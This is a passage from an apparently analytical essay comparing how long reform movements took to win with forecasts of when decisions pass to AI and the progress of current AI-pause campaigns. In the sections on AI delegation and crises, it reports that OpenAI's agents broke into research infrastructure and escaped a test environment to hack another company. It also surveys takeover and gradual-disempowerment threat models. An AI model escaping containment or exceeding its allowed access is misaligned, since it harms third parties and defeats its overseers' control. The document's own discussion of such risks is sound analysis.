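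The results for the Tea Party and for recent movements conflict less on voting than they seem to, because Gethin and Pons could only rule out county-level changes in support for Trump of more than three percentage points. They could have missed an effect as large as the Tea Party's 1.6 points. The results do conflict on beliefs. Madestam and colleagues found shifts of around five or six points, but from a survey of about 1,100 people, compared with nearly 500,000 in the main survey Gethin and Pons used. I therefore trust Gethin and Pons's smaller effects more as a guide to the typical protest.

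The Tea Party may also have been unusual in leaving behind lasting local groups. Many of them began when strangers met at a rally, and they kept meeting, raising money and backing candidates. Gethin and Pons note that many recent protests have been spontaneous and lacked stable leaders. *Do Protests Work?*, a review limited to the strongest causal studies, reports 90% confidence that protests work in some contexts but leaves open how far that applies elsewhere.

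State policing laws show how fast a response can come. Political Science Now's *Will the Recent Black Lives Matter Protests Lead to Police Reform?* reports that, compared with 2013, state legislatures passed three times as many police reform bills in 2014, twelve times as many in 2015 and five times as many in 2016. The increase is only correlated with protest and news coverage, and implementing reforms was often harder than passing them. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* describes wide gaps in implementation and finds that whether local reforms survived depended partly on which party controlled the state legislature.

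### The Townsend Plan

Amenta's research on the Townsend Plan is the most complete case that political conditions decide how much a movement achieves. Francis Townsend, a California doctor who proposed paying $200 a month to everyone aged sixty or over, published his idea in a local newspaper in September 1933 and set up an organisation in January 1934. Congress never enacted his plan but improved old-age benefits three times in the next 17 years.

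| Date | What Congress did | Years since January 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| August 1935 | Created old-age insurance and federal grants for state old-age assistance | 1½ |
| August 1939 | Added benefits for wives, widows and children, and moved the first monthly payments from 1942 to 1940 | 5½ |
| August 1950 | Brought in about ten million more people and raised benefits by about 77% on average | 16½ |

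The Townsend movement can't take credit for starting the 1935 Social Security Act. In June 1934, when Townsend's organisation was five months old, President Roosevelt appointed the committee that drafted the act. Pressure from older people could still have affected what the bill contained or how readily Congress passed it. In June 1939 the House rejected a Townsend bill by 302 to 97, but two months later Congress made Social Security more generous. By 1950 the organisation was much weaker, so it is harder to argue that it influenced that year's changes.

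Dates alone don't show how much the movement contributed, so Amenta and his colleagues also compared states and individual politicians. Where the Townsend Plan was better organised, the candidates it endorsed were more likely to win. Spending on old-age programmes was higher where endorsed legislators held office, and senators' votes on a major pension bill depended partly on the movement's electoral work. Amenta concluded that the movement had a large effect overall, but that it varied greatly between states and over time.

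A group can miss its goal and still win benefits. A politician who thinks a pension of $200 a month is absurd may still support a smaller one for fear of losing older people's votes. The demand for $200 helped greatly in recruiting members, but it also did some harm, because opponents used it to discredit the movement's own bills, which offered more modest pensions. The organisation had put most of its effort into recruitment and too little into lobbying, and could not present coherent testimony to Congress.

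### The political mediation model

Amenta's general explanation is the political mediation model. A movement needs many committed supporters and plausible demands, but it gets results mainly when politicians or officials see some advantage in helping the people it speaks for. A modest protest may be enough if the government and the relevant officials are already sympathetic; otherwise, the movement has to threaten something they value, usually their seats.

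Amenta and colleagues list five conditions that a far-reaching national reform in the United States probably requires: a favourable balance of parties, an issue already on the agenda, a well-organised movement, credible arguments, and a strategy such as rewarding friends and punishing opponents at elections.

In an invented example where each of the five conditions holds in half of all years, independently of the others, all five coincide in one year out of 32, so the average wait is 32 years. The last three are largely under a movement's control, and a movement that always keeps them in place needs only the first two to coincide. That happens one year in four, so its average wait is four years. Real conditions tend to persist for several years at a time, so actual waits would be less regular, but the example shows how organisation can greatly shorten the wait even when an election seems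 to decide the date.

The evidence for the model is good but easy to overstate. In 47 of the 50 cases with a positive effect, the size of the effect depended on something else, most often which party was in power. But most of the researchers were looking for such a dependence, and anyone who tests enough combinations will probably find one. Anyone with a list of five conditions can also explain almost any failure after it happens. The comparisons of Townsend endorsements and senators' votes are more convincing because their results could have contradicted the model.

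### What fast studies and long histories miss

The studies with the clearest evidence of cause and effect mostly cover a few weeks to a few years, because the longer researchers wait, the more other things change. These studies can miss effects that take a generation. Gethin and Pons cite research finding that the first Earth Day protests, in 1970, increased support for the environment in the long run, but only among people who were of school age at the time, so a survey of adults in 1971 would probably have found no effect.

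County comparisons also miss effects that are the same everywhere. If a march in Washington changes minds equally across the country, opinion will shift as much in counties without local protests as in counties with them, and the comparison will show no effect. National data would show the shift, but whatever set off the march may have changed minds too, so the march's own effect would again be unclear.

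Long histories can capture slow and national effects, but they usually cover one case with dozens of possible causes. For example, the years between Seneca Falls and the Nineteenth Amendment included a civil war, the growth of cities and a world war. Amenta and colleagues want historians to show that a movement changed something specific, such as a leader's plans, the text of a bill, a decisive vote or the speed of implementation. They also recommend comparing places. One analysis they cite found that the suffrage movement had no effect in the states where it was mobilised, because conditions there favoured organising more than winning.

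### Three ways to read the same wait

The federal ban on job discrimination, which became law in July 1964, shows how much the choice of theory can change a duration.

| View of movements | Natural start date | Years to the law |
|---|---|---|
| They cause most major reforms | January 1941, Randolph calls for a march on Washington | 23½ |
| Reform follows opinion | February 1946, a majority of senators vote to end debate on a fair employment bill | 18 |
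| They matter under the right conditions | June 1963, Kennedy sends Congress a bill after Birmingham | 1 |

If movements cause most major reforms, the 23½ years are roughly how long the movement needed to win the reform, and an earlier or stronger movement would have won sooner. In Piven and Richard Cloward's version of this view, as Giugni describes it, governments make concessions during unrest and usually withdraw them once it subsides, so a record of how long a win took may also need to show how long it lasted.

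If reform follows public opinion, the wait for reform should be counted from when most people support the change, and the earlier years should be attributed to whatever changed their minds. The senators' vote is only a proxy for public opinion, but the 18-year wait after it is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this view. Support was not enough while most voters considered the issue unimportant and a minority could filibuster.

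In Amenta's view, progress was fast in the last year because several conditions were finally in place at once, and the earlier decades were spent partly preparing and partly waiting. This view fits the evidence best, but it means the total time one movement took is a poor forecast for another, which may start with more of the conditions in place or wait much longer for them.

None of the three counts shows how many years sooner a law came because of the movement, which is what a campaigner would most like to know. Agnone's figures imply that the movement shortened a ten-year wait for an environmental law by about ten months. Nobody has a comparably direct estimate for suffrage, emancipation or the Civil Rights Act.

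## Forecasts of when decisions will pass to AI systems

Recent forecasts of when AI could take over most professional work range from 2027 to 2050 or later. Part of that range, like part of the variation in how long reform movements took, comes from using different end points. A forecast can give the date when AI is able to do a task, when organisations let it do the task, or when the handover becomes hard to reverse.

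The date when decisions pass to AI could mean any of several events, which could be years apart. For example, an AI system might judge disability claims as accurately as a benefits office's staff in 2027, but the office might keep a person checking every claim until 2031, when a new law lets the system decide alone. By 2036, the last experienced assessors might have retired, and going back would mean training replacements from scratch.

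*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes six events, including AI taking over AI research with humans "functionally out of the loop" and a point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Most numerical forecasts are about capability, so there is much less information about when the other events might happen.

### The forecasts for 2027

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless a substantial deliberate slowdown prevents it. They define this roughly as when an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating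 AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

Both dates are for when AI systems reach a given level of capability. The first definition mentions a company's preference, but a company with that preference could still keep its researchers for legal reasons or as a check on the AI. The slowdown condition also matters, because the forecasters are calling for a pause and their date assumes that companies carry on without one.

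Their most important evidence came from a study of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on benchmarks with clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the estimate by Lifland and colleagues that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its old level. The same calculation at the ends of METR's interval gives 1.4 and 2.4.

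If AI speeds up AI research, the next models should speed it up further. Lifland and colleagues projected this in several ways. The simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, and a later date when they also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend a recent trend and several rely on evidence from the same company. METR also did not run a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check much of its strongest evidence because Anthropic had it redacted.

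The group has also changed its forecasts a good deal this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter forecasts.

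The group deserves credit for revising its forecasts often, but the November change was much larger than the others and depended mainly on one report. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The forecasters conclude that the model was wrong, but METR's estimate could also be too high.

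Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more worried, and by Mowshowitz's account sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Nobody has observed either event, so these dates deserve less confidence than the capability forecasts.

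OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). This date is a target rather than a forecast. The system would work under human supervision, so meeting the target would not by itself take research decisions away from people.

### The forecasts for 2047 and 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

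The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The assumption makes the chance of AGI by 2050 look like 50%, when it is lower. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and assigns half of that probability to the years before 2050, gives it a 40% chance by then. On the experts' figures, the overall chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

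The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different milestones and rest on different assumptions, so the gap between them does not measure how much the forecasters disagree. A superhuman AI researcher has to master one field, while the panel's AGI has to master every desk job. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, a condition the panel's question did not include. The panel also answered about six months before METR published its assessment.

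The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, and their different definitions explain only part of the gap between their forecasts. Top-expert-dominating AI is about as broad as the panel's AGI and requires more skill, since it has to beat the best experts rather than a professional at the 90th percentile. The panel's rules on cost, commercial release and majority agreement could add some years to its forecast, but probably not twenty.

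So far, AI has advanced faster than the panel expected. Panel members predicted the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. A preview of one Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the most famous problems in mathematics, and AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

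If the institute repeated the AGI question now, the medians would probably be earlier. But answers in mathematics and software are fairly easy to check, so quick progress there may be weak evidence of similar progress in nursing management or diplomacy.

The experts also expect AI to matter a great deal before AGI arrives. On average, they gave a 70% chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 will at least match that of electricity. Organisations could therefore hand many decisions to AI well before AGI arrives, even if AGI comes late.

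### Whether institutions will set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress. They place their view on a chart of how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI company leaders rank high only on the first, and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption rank high only on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously.

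Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes five years and trials take seven. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from twelve years to eight, and even instant discovery would still leave seven years of trials. OpenAI describes a similar effect in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort.

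Self-driving cars already show a gap between the first date and the second. Kapoor and colleagues note that people resist them even though they are safer than human drivers. Public doubts could delay other uses of AI too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

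The argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor does not claim in either piece that AI will matter little. He and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they treat slow clinical trials as a problem to solve, so the bottlenecks could ease.

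They also doubt that AI can yet do research without a clear test of success. When they first tested this, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This evidence about the capability date counts against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although a few months of progress could make it outdated.

The argument that institutional bottlenecks will delay a handover to AI is weaker for AI research than for medicine or law. An AI company has strong reasons to let software run its experiments and needs no licence to do so. AI could therefore take over much of AI research while courts and hospitals are still writing their rules. But the argument is consistent with a delay of either three years or thirty, so it cannot be used to predict when a handover will happen.

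### What AI companies already hand over

Delegation to AI means letting AI systems make or carry out decisions that people or institutions made before. The most detailed measurements come from companies that build AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI gives these figures from it:

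| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents explain some of the increase, but the mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may have learned what to delegate. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

Anthropic's measure is closer to the share of all its research work. The company found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution. Claude also wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), so an AI system can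 evidently write nearly all of a company's code while people still direct most of the work.

People have handed AI systems more of the work than of the decisions. According to OpenAI's September report, staff still set research priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of its agents' output. In one case at Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a faulty data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If engineers approve almost every such request, the decision may in practice pass to AI without anyone recording when it happened.

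OpenAI's experience offers some evidence on whether companies can take work back from AI systems. In July, after agents broke into its research infrastructure, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It restricted its Astra model further in August, and the computing power used for the affected training on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. Work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI could still stop a particular project, but much of the activity moved to other models.

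A smaller change at OpenAI suggests how a handover could become harder to reverse. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped the sessions. Restarting them would be easy today but much harder once the people who knew the answers had left.

AI companies have the newest models and staff who know how to use them, so most other employers have probably delegated much less.

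### The dispute over ceding decisions

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should hand over decisions to AI at all. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, keeping people in charge would lead to more deaths.

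Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills also listed earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many other cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

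Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He does not want AI to govern society, but he thought more independence for AI was often desirable in completing tasks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, gives his examples: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He also favoured limits on AI building more powerful AI by itself. According to The Straits Times, he did not address his earlier remarks.

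His distinction between tasks and governing works well for clear cases, such as driving a car or passing a law. But judging a disability claim is both, because it is routine office work that also decides what the state owes someone. A government could keep humans in every elected post and still pass much of its power to AI one task at a time.

All three executives reject handing society over to AI, so they agree more than their argument suggests. Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The harder disagreement is over which tasks to hand to AI and who could take them back, and none of their statements gives a date for either.

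### The forecasts by source

| Source | Milestone | Forecast | Survey or publication date | Which date it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 November 2026 | Capability |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 10 November 2026 | Capability |
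| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | 18 November 2026 | Capability |
| Mowshowitz | Point of no return | Possible but unlikely in 2027 | 18 November 2026 | Hard to reverse |
| Christiano, reported by Mowshowitz | Potential AI takeover | Within 6 to 12 months | November 2026 | Hard to reverse |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (company target) | 6 September 2026 | Capability |
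| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Capability, plus release and cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Capability, plus release and cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Impact at least equal to electricity's | 70% chance by 2040 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Closest to use by organisations |
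| Kapoor and colleagues | Transformation of society | No date; human and organisational change sets the pace | 10 November 2026 | Use by organisations |

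## Whether the historical durations apply to AI

Winning the vote in 1920 rather than 1890 did not make it any less effective for the American women who lived to use it. A law limiting delegation to AI may be different, because if the movement for it took as long as the suffragists did, people might lose the power to enforce the law before it passed.

### The argument that reform may come too late

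*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Companies and states that hand work to AI would tend to outcompete those that don't, so people could lose influence gradually, without any AI system trying to seize power. Employers could replace strikers with AI. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to please voters, and its police could use AI to stop protests before they grew.

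The paper doesn't compare this process with the length of past campaigns. Concluding that reform will come too late requires assuming that AI will take over important decisions faster than a movement can win, that people will lose leverage as it does, and that a late win couldn't reverse the change.

The assumption about speed depends on which forecast is right. Kulveit and colleagues give no date themselves, but they quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 40% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction. The campaigns for a pause began in 2023, so they would have 7 to 17 years, less than the 20.5-year median for successful national campaigns in the Bridgespan tally. If AI that can do every desk job doesn't arrive until 2050, a campaign that took the median time would win before then.

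*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. A successful campaign for a pause would interrupt that progress, so anyone who makes this assumption is partly assuming that the campaign fails.

If AI could replace workers, movements that relied on strikes would lose more leverage than others. Strikes helped put the Wagner Act on the agenda, but British abolitionists relied mainly on petitions, lobbying and candidates' pledges, so being replaceable at work would have hurt them little. Almost any movement would have trouble influencing a government that no longer needed its voters.

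Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence for that danger is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one. As long as elections can remove a government, politicians have a reason to care even about voters who pay little or no tax.

People also still have most of this leverage. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of the US economy has stayed at around 60% for over a century. That share would have to fall a lot before strikes and taxes stopped mattering, so this part of the argument is a reason to expect a movement's chances to decline over time, not to think they are already poor.

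The claim that a late win would be useless has the least evidence behind it. Prohibition lasted only 14 years even though it was in the Constitution, but people still knew how to brew beer when it ended. Taking decisions back from AI could require retraining staff, which would be expensive but possible, unless people had also lost the political means to insist on it.

Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries with strict rules could fall behind those without. British abolitionists faced a milder version of this problem as long as France could take over the slave trade Britain gave up.

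### Dating the current efforts

The table applies the rules used for past movements. Efforts that haven't won run to 5 December 2026.

| Effort | Start date | End date | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter for a six-month pause | March 2023, publication | None | 3 years 8 months so far |
| PauseAI | May 2023, founding | None | 3½ years so far |
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021, official proposal | February 2025, bans apply | 3 years 9 months |
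| EU AI Act, all rules | April 2021, official proposal | August 2028, last rules due to apply | 7 years 3 months |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23 September 2026, bill unveiled | None | 10 weeks so far |
| Lawsuit to halt new AI models | 12 November 2026, filing | None | 3 weeks so far |

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the labs carried on, so the letter failed to win the immediate pause it demanded. The wider movement for a pause is a censored case, meaning that it hasn't succeeded yet but still could.

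Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the Netherlands two months later. NAVCO counts a campaign against a government as started only when it has repeated events with at least 1,000 people, so PauseAI's campaign may not have started yet by that rule. About 1,000 people marched in London on 21 November 2026, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, attributes that march to PauseAI and reports only hundreds of people at a London march that other groups organised on 5 December.

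American campaigners for an AI freeze can build on the work of older organisations, as the suffrage association founded in 1890 did. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen among the partners in a national walkout on 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that protesters demanded regulation by Congress and a freeze on rapid AI development.

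The EU AI Act is the only effort in the table that has produced binding rules. Officials proposed it two years before PauseAI existed, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a protest movement can win. It gives some support to the worry about speed, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, had to add a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs during negotiations (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

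The act entered into force in August 2024, but the EU has since postponed some of its most important parts. Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring people for credit, were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Council approved the delay on 29 June, about five weeks before the first of the original deadlines (Council of the European Union, 2026).

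The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments as reasons for the postponement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU mostly gained time.

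*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill from Sanders and Casar, would go much further. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

Casar and Sanders proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence amid calls from industry and government for a pause (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Some AI company employees supported the bill, but it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by early December.

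Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. President Trump, who has resisted stricter oversight, could still veto it. The date of a first bill is also a poor guide to when a movement will win. For example, the states ratified Senator Sargent's women's suffrage amendment 42 years after he introduced it.

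A lawsuit could in principle work faster, because a judge can issue an order without waiting for an election. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law and say the companies are endangering public health. An order this sweeping would almost certainly face appeals.

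### Whether public opinion is already favourable

Campaigners for AI limits may need to do less persuading than earlier movements did. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Both 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. Support for same-sex marriage reached a similar level only in the year its campaign won.

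Other polls from 2026 had similar results. In February, 63% of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found that 71% said it was advancing too quickly in early May, as did majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents a few weeks later. The questions differed, and Pew recorded 16% as unsure, so the small differences between these polls don't show a trend.

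Public concern about the pace of AI is a weak basis for forecasting a particular law, because a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a ban. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about half give the same importance to promoting innovation. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

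The federal ban on job discrimination came 18 years after a majority of senators tried to bring a fair employment bill to a vote. Favourable opinion probably shortens the wait for AI rules, but it may not remove the longest part of that wait.

### Whether crises or partial rules would be enough

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with that incident and alleges that OpenAI took days to discover it. The Sanders and Casar bill came about two months after the hack, the national walkout three months after, and the lawsuit four months after.

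The timing suggests that the incident sped up campaigning, though leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown by September. The incident has not yet led to a federal law. Even the Civil Rights Act, which followed decades of organising, took 15 months to pass after the Birmingham campaign began.

A crisis is also least likely in the scenario that worries Kulveit and colleagues, a gradual loss of human influence. This loss could coincide with strong economic growth, so there might be no single event to protest. Dramatic AI failures could quickly lead to rules against such failures, while offices kept handing routine decisions to AI.

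Partial rules may be a better answer to gradual change. The first eight bans in the EU's AI Act, on practices such as social scoring, took effect 18 months before most of the act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Britain's 1806 act ended much of its slave trade a year before the full ban. A rule that kept people involved in decisions about benefits or hiring would preserve the skills needed to take those decisions back from AI later.

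But partial rules can become formalities, as the 1802 factory act did. Human oversight would not be a check on AI if the official approved every recommendation. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's rules, including its requirements for human oversight in hiring and credit decisions, so there is little evidence yet on whether those requirements work.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations will set the pace of AI adoption, adoption will be slow. A movement would then have more years to campaign, and workers would keep their leverage for more of that time. Adoption may be faster in AI research.

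### The chance of winning within ten years

Suppose a movement has the same chance of winning every year and a median wait of 20 years. Half of such movements would still be waiting after 20 years and a quarter after 40. The chance of winning within T years is therefore:

1 − 2^(−T/20)

On this estimate, a movement's chance of winning is about 3% within one year, 7% within two, 16% within five, 29% within ten and 56% by 2050. Much of the disagreement over whether reform can come in time is therefore about the deadline.

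These figures are too high for a typical movement because the 20-year median comes from a list of movements that won. If only half of all movements ever win, and the winning movements follow the formula, every figure falls by half.

The chance of winning may be even lower in the first few years. By Bridgespan's dating, all ten of its successful campaigns took at least 11 years. If the chance had been the same every year, we would expect about three of them to have won sooner, and the probability that none would is only about 2%. With a better start date, Social Security did take less than 11 years, but most of these campaigns seem to have needed long preparation before they had much chance of winning.

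A crisis would also violate the assumption of a constant chance, but in the other direction. The table compares hypothetical cases that all start from the 20-year median.

| Assumption | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annual chance never changes | 3% | 16% | 29% |
| Half of all movements can never win | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A crisis raises the chance to 20% in each of the first two years | 20% | 42% | 51% |
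| Lost leverage halves the annual chance every five years | 3% | 12% | 17% |

Two years of crisis change the chance of winning policy change within ten years more than anything else in the table, and nobody knows how many such years there will be for AI.

All these figures are for a win in one place. If limits had to pass separately in the United States, the EU and China, each with an independent 29% chance within ten years, the chance of all three passing in that time would be under 3%. Governments influence one another, so the true chance could be much higher, especially if they negotiated a treaty.

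The case of lost leverage comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. After five years, the chance of having won differs from the constant case by only four percentage points. But because the annual chance keeps halving, each further year adds less, and even a movement that never gave up would have less than a one in four chance of ever winning.
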